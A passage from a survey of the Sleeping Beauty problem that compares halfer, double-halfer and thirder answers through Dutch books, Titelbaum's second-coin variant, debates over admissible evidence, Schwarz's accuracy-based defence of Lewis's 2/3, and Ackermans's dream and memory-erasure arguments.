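Schwarz's comparison with the clone does not help here, because Beauty makes the Monday bet only once. It also makes no difference whether she follows causal or evidential decision theory. The bookmaker knows nothing that she does not, since both know what day it is. She also forgets nothing between the two bets.

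Double halfers, like thirders, avoid this Dutch book. Their credence in heads after the Monday news is 1/2, so they would pay at most $15 for the second ticket and break even. The Dutch book is therefore an objection specifically to Lewis's 2/3.

Double halfers also face a Dutch book, which Bostrom himself presents. Before Beauty learns that it is Monday, the bookmaker offers her a bet that wins her $10 if it is Monday and the coin landed heads, and loses her $20 if it is Monday and the coin landed tails. After she learns that it is Monday, he offers her an even $15 bet on tails. If she takes both bets, she loses $5. Bostrom replies that she should refuse the first bet because she would be accepting it twice if the coin landed tails. But as he acknowledges, no money changes hands on Tuesday, so it is unclear why the second acceptance should matter. Bradley adds a bet on its being Monday,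 so that she loses money whichever day it is, and considers this version a strong argument against the hybrid view.

Bradley's use of this argument creates a difficulty for his own side. David Christensen objected to Dutch books spread over time because a bookmaker can also profit from a husband and wife who disagree, though neither is irrational. Bradley answers that a person, unlike a couple, should respond to evidence as she judged beforehand that she would. The Lewisian halfer meets that standard between waking and the Monday news, but Draper and Pust exploit the difference between her credences on Sunday and on Monday afternoon. If she says that those credences need not fit together, double halfers can ask why their own credences before and after the Monday news must.

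### Reflection and the thirder's losses

On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, even though she knows it will be 2/3 by Monday afternoon however the coin lands. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* points out that this violates Reflection, arguably more seriously than the thirder's foreseen move to 1/3, because Beauty knows what day it is when her credence is 2/3.

Reflection has well-known exceptions. Bostrom notes that if you expect to have forgotten in a year whether it rained today, your future uncertainty is no reason to doubt it now. This kind of exception applies to the thirder, whose credence is 1/3 while she cannot tell whether the drug has already erased her memory of a day, but it does not obviously apply to the Lewisian, whose credence is 2/3 once she knows that it is Monday and that she has forgotten nothing.

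A Lewisian might appeal to a case by Frank Arntzenius that Conitzer discusses. A man has one of two experiences, depending on a coin toss, and knows that false memories of the first will later replace any memories of the second. If he has the first, he is certain of how the coin landed, but he knows that he will later be only 1/2 confident, even though nobody tampers with his memory. So a mere threat to someone's memory can justify a foreseen change in credence. But the man loses information, since he can no longer tell whether his memory is genuine, whereas Beauty has all her earlier information back once she learns that it is Monday.

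Schwarz concedes that a bookmaker can exploit the halfer, citing Draper and Pust among others. He thinks this is to be expected, because an ideally rational person would keep track of the day throughout, and the experiment may prevent Beauty from doing so. He adds that thirders are no better off. On Sunday, a bookmaker can offer a thirder a deal that pays her $8 on heads and costs her $7 on tails. When she wakes on Monday, he can offer another that costs her $9 on heads and pays her $6 on tails. With a credence of 1/3 in heads, she values the second deal at −$3 + $4 = $1 and accepts it. Together, the two deals lose her $1 however the coin lands.

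The usual objection is that an offer made only on Monday either reveals the day to Beauty or relies on information that only the bookmaker has. Schwarz therefore has the bookmaker offer the second deal at every waking, but the deal takes effect only if Beauty says "deal" each time she wakes, and it pays out only once. By causal decision theory, a thirder should say "deal" if she is at least 3/4 confident that, supposing tails, she also says it at the other waking. She then loses $1 for certain.

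Whether a halfer or a thirder is vulnerable to a Dutch book also depends on how she chooses among bets. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists, whether they are halfers or thirders. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) argues that accepting only bets that make her wealth grow protects a thirder from Dutch books, but not a halfer.

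Schwarz's reply shows that thirders can be Dutch-booked too, but the two losses are not equivalent. The thirder in his example loses because she has to act without knowing the day, on a deal whose outcome depends on what she does at another waking. The Lewisian halfer knows what day it is when she makes each of Draper and Pust's bets, and the payoffs do not depend on anything she does at other times.

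## Later tests of admissibility and a new case for 2/3, 2010–2026

Double halfers avoid Draper and Pust's bets because they keep Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. In 2012 the philosopher Michael Titelbaum devised a variant of the experiment in which double halfers cannot assign a credence of 1/2 to heads on every future toss of a fair coin.

### A second coin

In Titelbaum's variant, the researchers toss a fair coin on Monday after Beauty wakes, and the result decides as usual whether they wake her on Tuesday. They also toss a coin on Tuesday, but nothing depends on that toss. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, not knowing the day, how confident should she be that today's toss will land heads?

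Today's toss lands heads if it is Monday and Monday's toss lands heads, or if it is Tuesday and Tuesday's toss lands heads. A halfer who divides tails equally between the two days gives the first possibility 1/2. She gives T2 a credence of 1/4, and half of that goes to heads on Tuesday's toss. Hence

P(today's toss lands heads) = 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8.

For a thirder, the same sum is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2.

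Titelbaum imagines the researchers putting the coin in Beauty's hand, assuring her that it is fair and that the toss cannot affect her present condition, and inviting her to toss it. Both kinds of halfer must say that she should expect heads, a result Titelbaum calls "ridiculous".

The result is worse for the double halfer, however. If a Lewisian halfer learns that it is Monday, her credence that today's toss will land heads becomes 2/3. If she learns that it is Tuesday, it becomes 1/2, because Monday's result has no bearing on Tuesday's toss. She gives Monday 3/4 and Tuesday 1/4, so her credence before learning the day is the weighted average of the two, 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. The double halfer also has a credence of 5/8 when she does not know the day, even though she knows that learning it would change her credence to 1/2, whichever day it was.

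Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2024), in *Too clever by halving*, state a principle that rules this out. If your credence in something would be r whether you learned that C is true or that C is false, it should be r now. The Lewisian can respect this principle in Titelbaum's variant because of Lewis's 2/3.

Button and colleagues argue that no halfer can respect the principle in every case. In their experiment, researchers toss a coin twice. If the first toss lands tails, they wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday if the second toss lands heads and on Tuesday if it lands tails. Halfers should say that when she wakes, her credence in heads on the first toss is 1/2. Suppose the researchers then tell her that it is Monday. She can rule out heads followed by tails, which had a probability of 1/4 on Sunday. That leaves 1/2 for tails and 1/4 for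 heads, so her credence in heads should be 1/3. The same reasoning gives 1/3 if it is Tuesday, so by the principle her credence in heads should already be 1/3 before she learns the day.

A Lewisian can respect the principle here too, by rejecting the 1/3. On this view, Beauty wakes and gives credence 1/4 to each combination of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday, and conditionalizing on either day leaves heads at 1/2. But this is hard to defend. Whether the researchers wake Beauty on Monday is an ordinary fact, and on Sunday her credence in heads given that they do is (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. On Monday afternoon she knows that they did. If they ran the experiment a thousand times, they would wake her on about 750 Mondays, and the first toss would have landed heads in only about 250 of those runs.

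### Which evidence is inadmissible

Titelbaum's case for giving today's toss 1/2 relies on the coin's known chance. Pust (2023), in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment*, replies that Beauty also knows some chances that support 5/8. These concern the experiment as a whole, and in particular the tosses on days when she is awake:

- There is a 1/2 chance of just one such toss, landing heads.
- There is a 1/4 chance of two such tosses, one landing heads and the other tails.
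- There is a 1/4 chance that no such toss lands heads.

Today's toss is certain to land heads in the first case, is equally likely to land heads or tails in the second, and cannot land heads in the third. The total is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8.

When known chances conflict, the usual advice is to rely on the more specific one. For a patient of eighty, a doctor should use the survival rate for patients over seventy rather than the rate for all patients. But in Titelbaum's variant, one chance is about a toss and the other is about a whole experiment, so neither is more specific. Pust concludes that each makes the other inadmissible, and that the chances alone do not settle Beauty's credence. If so, neither thirders nor double halfers can derive their answers from the chances.

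Pust does not extend this help to Lewis. In the original problem, the coin's chance of heads is 1/2, and Beauty has no competing chance of 2/3 to cite after the Monday news. Lewis could answer that he does not need one, because the report of a witness who saw how the coin landed is inadmissible even though it supplies no competing chance.

In *A double-halfer embarrassment*, Ackermans (2025) rejects the claim that both derivations fail. Admissibility is relative to a proposition, so the same evidence may be inadmissible for Monday's toss and admissible for today's. The derivation of 5/8 starts from a credence of 1/2 in heads on Monday's toss, which is what halfers and thirders disagree about.

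Ackermans argues that this step uses inadmissible evidence. Because Beauty is awake today, she knows that either Monday's toss lands tails or today is Monday. Learning "A or B" raises your credence in A unless you were already certain that at least one of them was true. Waking therefore raises her credence that Monday's toss lands tails above its chance. To make sense of her credences without this evidence, Ackermans imagines her asleep but dreaming lucidly, with a credence of 1/2 in heads and no idea which day it is.

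One objection draws on Pust's earlier claim that nobody can conditionalize on evidence like "I am awake today". Ackermans answers that the argument only compares what a rational person would believe with and without the evidence, and doesn't require anyone to move from one state to the other.

Ackermans uses Lewis's own idea, that centred evidence can override a known chance, to argue against him. Lewis thinks the news that it is Monday overrides the chance, but Ackermans thinks that waking does and that the Monday news undoes the effect. Once Beauty knows that it is Monday, she learns nothing about the coin from being awake, since the researchers wake her on Monday however it lands.

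### Today's toss and Monday's toss

Schwarz's 2010 blog post *Sleeping Beauty is testing a hypothesis* shows that every camp needs some exception to the chance rule. In its version of the experiment, the researchers toss a fair coin before they wake Beauty on Monday. If it lands tails, they erase her memory that night and toss it again on Tuesday. If it lands heads, they do neither.

If today's toss landed tails, so did Monday's. If today is Monday, they are the same toss, and if today is Tuesday, there would have been no toss today unless Monday's had landed tails. The reverse does not hold, because today could be Tuesday, with tails on Monday's toss and heads on today's. As long as Beauty thinks this is possible, she must be more confident of tails on Monday's toss than on today's. She therefore cannot give both a credence of 1/2, even though she knows that the coin is fair.

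| | Tails on Monday's toss | Tails on today's toss |
|---|---|---|
| Halfers | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Thirders | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Therefore, anyone who lets Beauty be unsure what day it is cannot object to Lewis merely because he lets centred evidence override a known chance. But this does not support his credence of 2/3, because the conflict exists only while Beauty is unsure of the day. Lewis makes his exception after she learns that it is Monday. By then she knows that today's toss and Monday's toss are the same, so she can give heads 1/2 under both descriptions and no exception is needed.

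The post suggests denying that a theory about the coin directly assigns a probability to statements like "today's toss landed tails". Perhaps the chance rule doesn't apply to such statements. It is harder to believe that the rule doesn't apply to "Monday's toss lands heads", which doesn't depend on what day it is now, and Lewis's Beauty has a credence of 2/3 in that statement too.

In the post, Schwarz also considers a Beauty who is unsure whether the coin is fair. If she is a halfer, learning that today's toss landed tails should count more strongly against fairness than learning that it landed heads, because she considers tails less likely than heads if the coin is fair. If she is a thirder, a similar oddity arises for Monday's toss. Schwarz describes himself as "a halfer about degrees of belief, but a thirder about objective support". He develops this distinction in his 2025 paper to defend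 Lewis's figures.

### Choosing credences for their accuracy

Schwarz treats the problem as one of planning. On Sunday, Beauty should choose the plan for changing her beliefs overnight that she expects to make them most accurate. An accuracy measure scores credences by how close they come to the truth. The Brier score, for example, penalizes a credence of x in heads by (1 − x)² if the coin lands heads and by x² if tails. Schwarz requires only that, under the chosen measure, anyone with a given set of probabilities should expect those probabilities to score best. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that conditionalization is the plan with the highest expected accuracy in ordinary cases.

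If Beauty cared only about accuracy on Monday morning, she would plan to wake up with Hawley's credences, certain that it is Monday. Because those would be badly wrong on Tuesday, Schwarz averages the accuracy of her credences over the two tails wakings. This gives the heads waking a weight of 1/2 and each tails waking a weight of 1/4. The best credences to wake up with match these weights, so P(H1) = 1/2 and P(T1) = P(T2) = 1/4. The Monday news rules out T2, and the most accurate response is a credence of 2/3 in heads.

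Beauty could instead add up the accuracy of the two tails wakings. All three wakings would then have the same weight, and the best credence in heads would be 1/3. Schwarz uses the story of Fred, who lives on a planet called Sunday, to argue against adding. While Fred sleeps, a machine will destroy his body and recreate it on a moon called Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, it will also create a copy on a second moon, Tuesday. If Fred added, he would wake up with a credence of 2/3 in tails. More generally, people who added would grow ever more confident, without any evidence, of any theory on which they keep splitting into copies. If accuracy scores are positive, adding also implies that it would be better to split into many people with very inaccurate beliefs than to remain one person with accurate ones.

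Schwarz holds that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads to degree 1/3. The rules of the experiment equally support heads and tails on each of the two days, and being awake rules out heads on Tuesday. Given that it is Monday, the evidence supports heads to degree 1/2. He thinks Beauty's credence in heads should nevertheless be 1/2 on waking and 2/3 on learning that it is Monday, because rational beliefs also depend on earlier beliefs and on the threat of losing information.

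Schwarz's defence is very different from Lewis's. Lewis says that Beauty may depart from the coin's chance because the news that it is Monday is special evidence about how the coin will land. Schwarz says that her evidence on Monday afternoon supports heads to the same degree as the chance, but that she should still be more confident of heads than that. If he is right, Lewis's 2/3 can be defended without appealing to inadmissible evidence.

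The averaging is doing most of the work. Suppose that the researchers tell Beauty the day as soon as she wakes. Schwarz says that on Sunday she should still plan to have a credence of 2/3 in heads if she hears that it is Monday. With the Brier score, she chooses x to minimize

1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/4 × x²,

and the answer is 2/3. Tails has a weight of only 1/4 here because the other 1/4 goes to Tuesday, when she will know that the coin landed tails. Averaged over wakings in this way, her later credence in heads has an expected value of 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2, which matches her credence on Sunday. But what she believes on Monday has no effect on her accuracy on Tuesday. If she just wanted her Monday credence to be as accurate as possible, heads and tails would each have a weight of 1/2, and she would choose 1/2.

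When Schwarz presented an early version of the argument in 2009, Kenny Easwaran raised a further difficulty about how confident of heads Beauty should be on Wednesday, when the experiment is over. If the two tails wakings are like two copies of Fred, the Monday copy has no successor, because the researchers erase its memories. Someone who wakes up on Wednesday could then rule out having been that copy, and her credence in heads would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz argues that her credence should instead be 1/2, since she was certain to wake up on Wednesday, and he shows how to obtain this answer using evidential decision theory. An analogy with betting suggests that causal decision theory gives the same answer, but he has no direct proof.

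### Beauty's dreams

In June 2026 Ackermans developed the idea of a dreaming Beauty into an argument against Lewisian halfers. Suppose that Beauty has a lucid dream early on Monday and another early on Tuesday, however the coin lands, and that she can reason perfectly well in her dreams. The argument has three steps:

1. While dreaming, she should have a credence of 1/2 in heads. Lewis holds that she learns nothing relevant to the coin between Sunday and waking, so she cannot have learned anything relevant by the time of the dream.
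2. She does not know which day it is, because the researchers erase her memory of Monday in any case. She must therefore give some credence to a fourth situation, H2, in which the coin lands heads and it is Tuesday. Her credence in H1 is then less than 1/2.
3. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out H2. Writing P* for her credences in the dream, conditionalization gives P(Heads) = P*(H1) / (P*(H1) + 1/2), which is less than 1/2.

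If P*(H1) is 0.4, for example, her credence in heads on waking is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If the four situations are equally likely in the dream, her credence is (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3, and the Monday news then raises it to 1/2. The argument uses Lewis's premise that only new relevant evidence should change her credence, but contradicts his claim that waking is irrelevant.

A Lewisian might say that Beauty should not conditionalize on being woken, because she could never have learned the opposite. Ackermans replies with an example in which you know that it is June but have no idea which day. Someone tosses a fair coin, and if it lands heads on any day but the first, you will die in five seconds. You could never learn that you had died, but if you are still alive after five seconds, you should be fairly sure that the coin landed tails. Conditionalization puts your credence in heads at 1/31. A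 rule that preserved the halfer's answer would leave it at 1/2, and you would have to be at least as confident that it was the first of June.

The more promising objection is that dreams change the case. Ackermans points out that neither Elga nor Lewis says that Beauty does not dream, and that remembering a dream gives her no evidence about the coin. If credences should depend only on evidence, she should have the same credence in heads whether or not she dreamt. Schwarz denies that credences should depend only on evidence, so he could say that an extra stage of belief makes a difference, but he would then have to explain why a Beauty who did not dream should ignore the credences she can work out she would have had if she had dreamt.

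### When the researchers erase her memory

Ackermans also found that Schwarz's result depends on a detail of his version of the experiment, in which the researchers erase Beauty's memory on Monday night only if the coin lands tails. The dream argument fails in that version because Beauty would remember Monday if she were dreaming on Tuesday after heads, so a dreamer with no such memory can already rule out H2.

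In Lewis's version, the researchers erase her memory on Monday night however the coin lands. If it lands heads, she next wakes on Wednesday, and her beliefs then also come directly from Sunday's. Schwarz's rule averages over every such occasion, so it splits the weight for heads between Monday and Wednesday, giving each 1/4. Each tails waking also gets 1/4, so her credence in heads on waking is 1/3. In Elga's version, the researchers erase her memory after every waking. The rule then splits the weight for tails between Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, so H1 gets 1/4 and T1 and T2 get 1/6 each. Her credence in heads on waking is (1/4) / (7/12) = 3/7.

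| Version | Memory erased | Heads on waking | Heads after the Monday news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | Monday night, only if tails | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Lewis | Monday night | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Elga | after every waking | 3/7 | 3/5 |

What Beauty will remember on Wednesday should surely not affect her credence on Monday. Ackermans adds a more extreme case in which, if the coin lands tails, the researchers wake Beauty on a million days but tell her the day at once on all except the first two. The rule spreads the weight for tails over all million days, so it leaves her about 99.9998% confident of heads when she wakes on Monday.

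Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over occasions that Beauty cannot tell apart. Wednesday no longer takes weight from Monday, and all these versions give 1/2 on waking and 2/3 after the Monday news. The repaired rule also supports the objection that dreams change the case. If Beauty dreams, it gives each of the four situations 1/4, and her credence in heads on waking is 1/3. (The preprint gives 1/2 for this last figure, but its own numbers imply 1/3.)

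Ackermans thinks this is the best available defence of Lewisian halfing but doubts that it is stable. If accuracy is what matters, Beauty should choose her waking credences by also considering how accurate she will be after she learns that it is Monday. Ackermans gives both stages equal weight, uses the Brier score, and calculates that Beauty's credence in heads on waking should be about 0.42. Conditionalizing on Monday then raises it to about 0.56.

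The repaired rule also makes Beauty's Monday credence in heads depend on when she learns what day it is. If the researchers tell her the moment she wakes, she can already tell Monday from Tuesday, so there is nothing to average. Heads and tails have equal weight on Monday, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. If they wait a minute before telling her, it should be 2/3.
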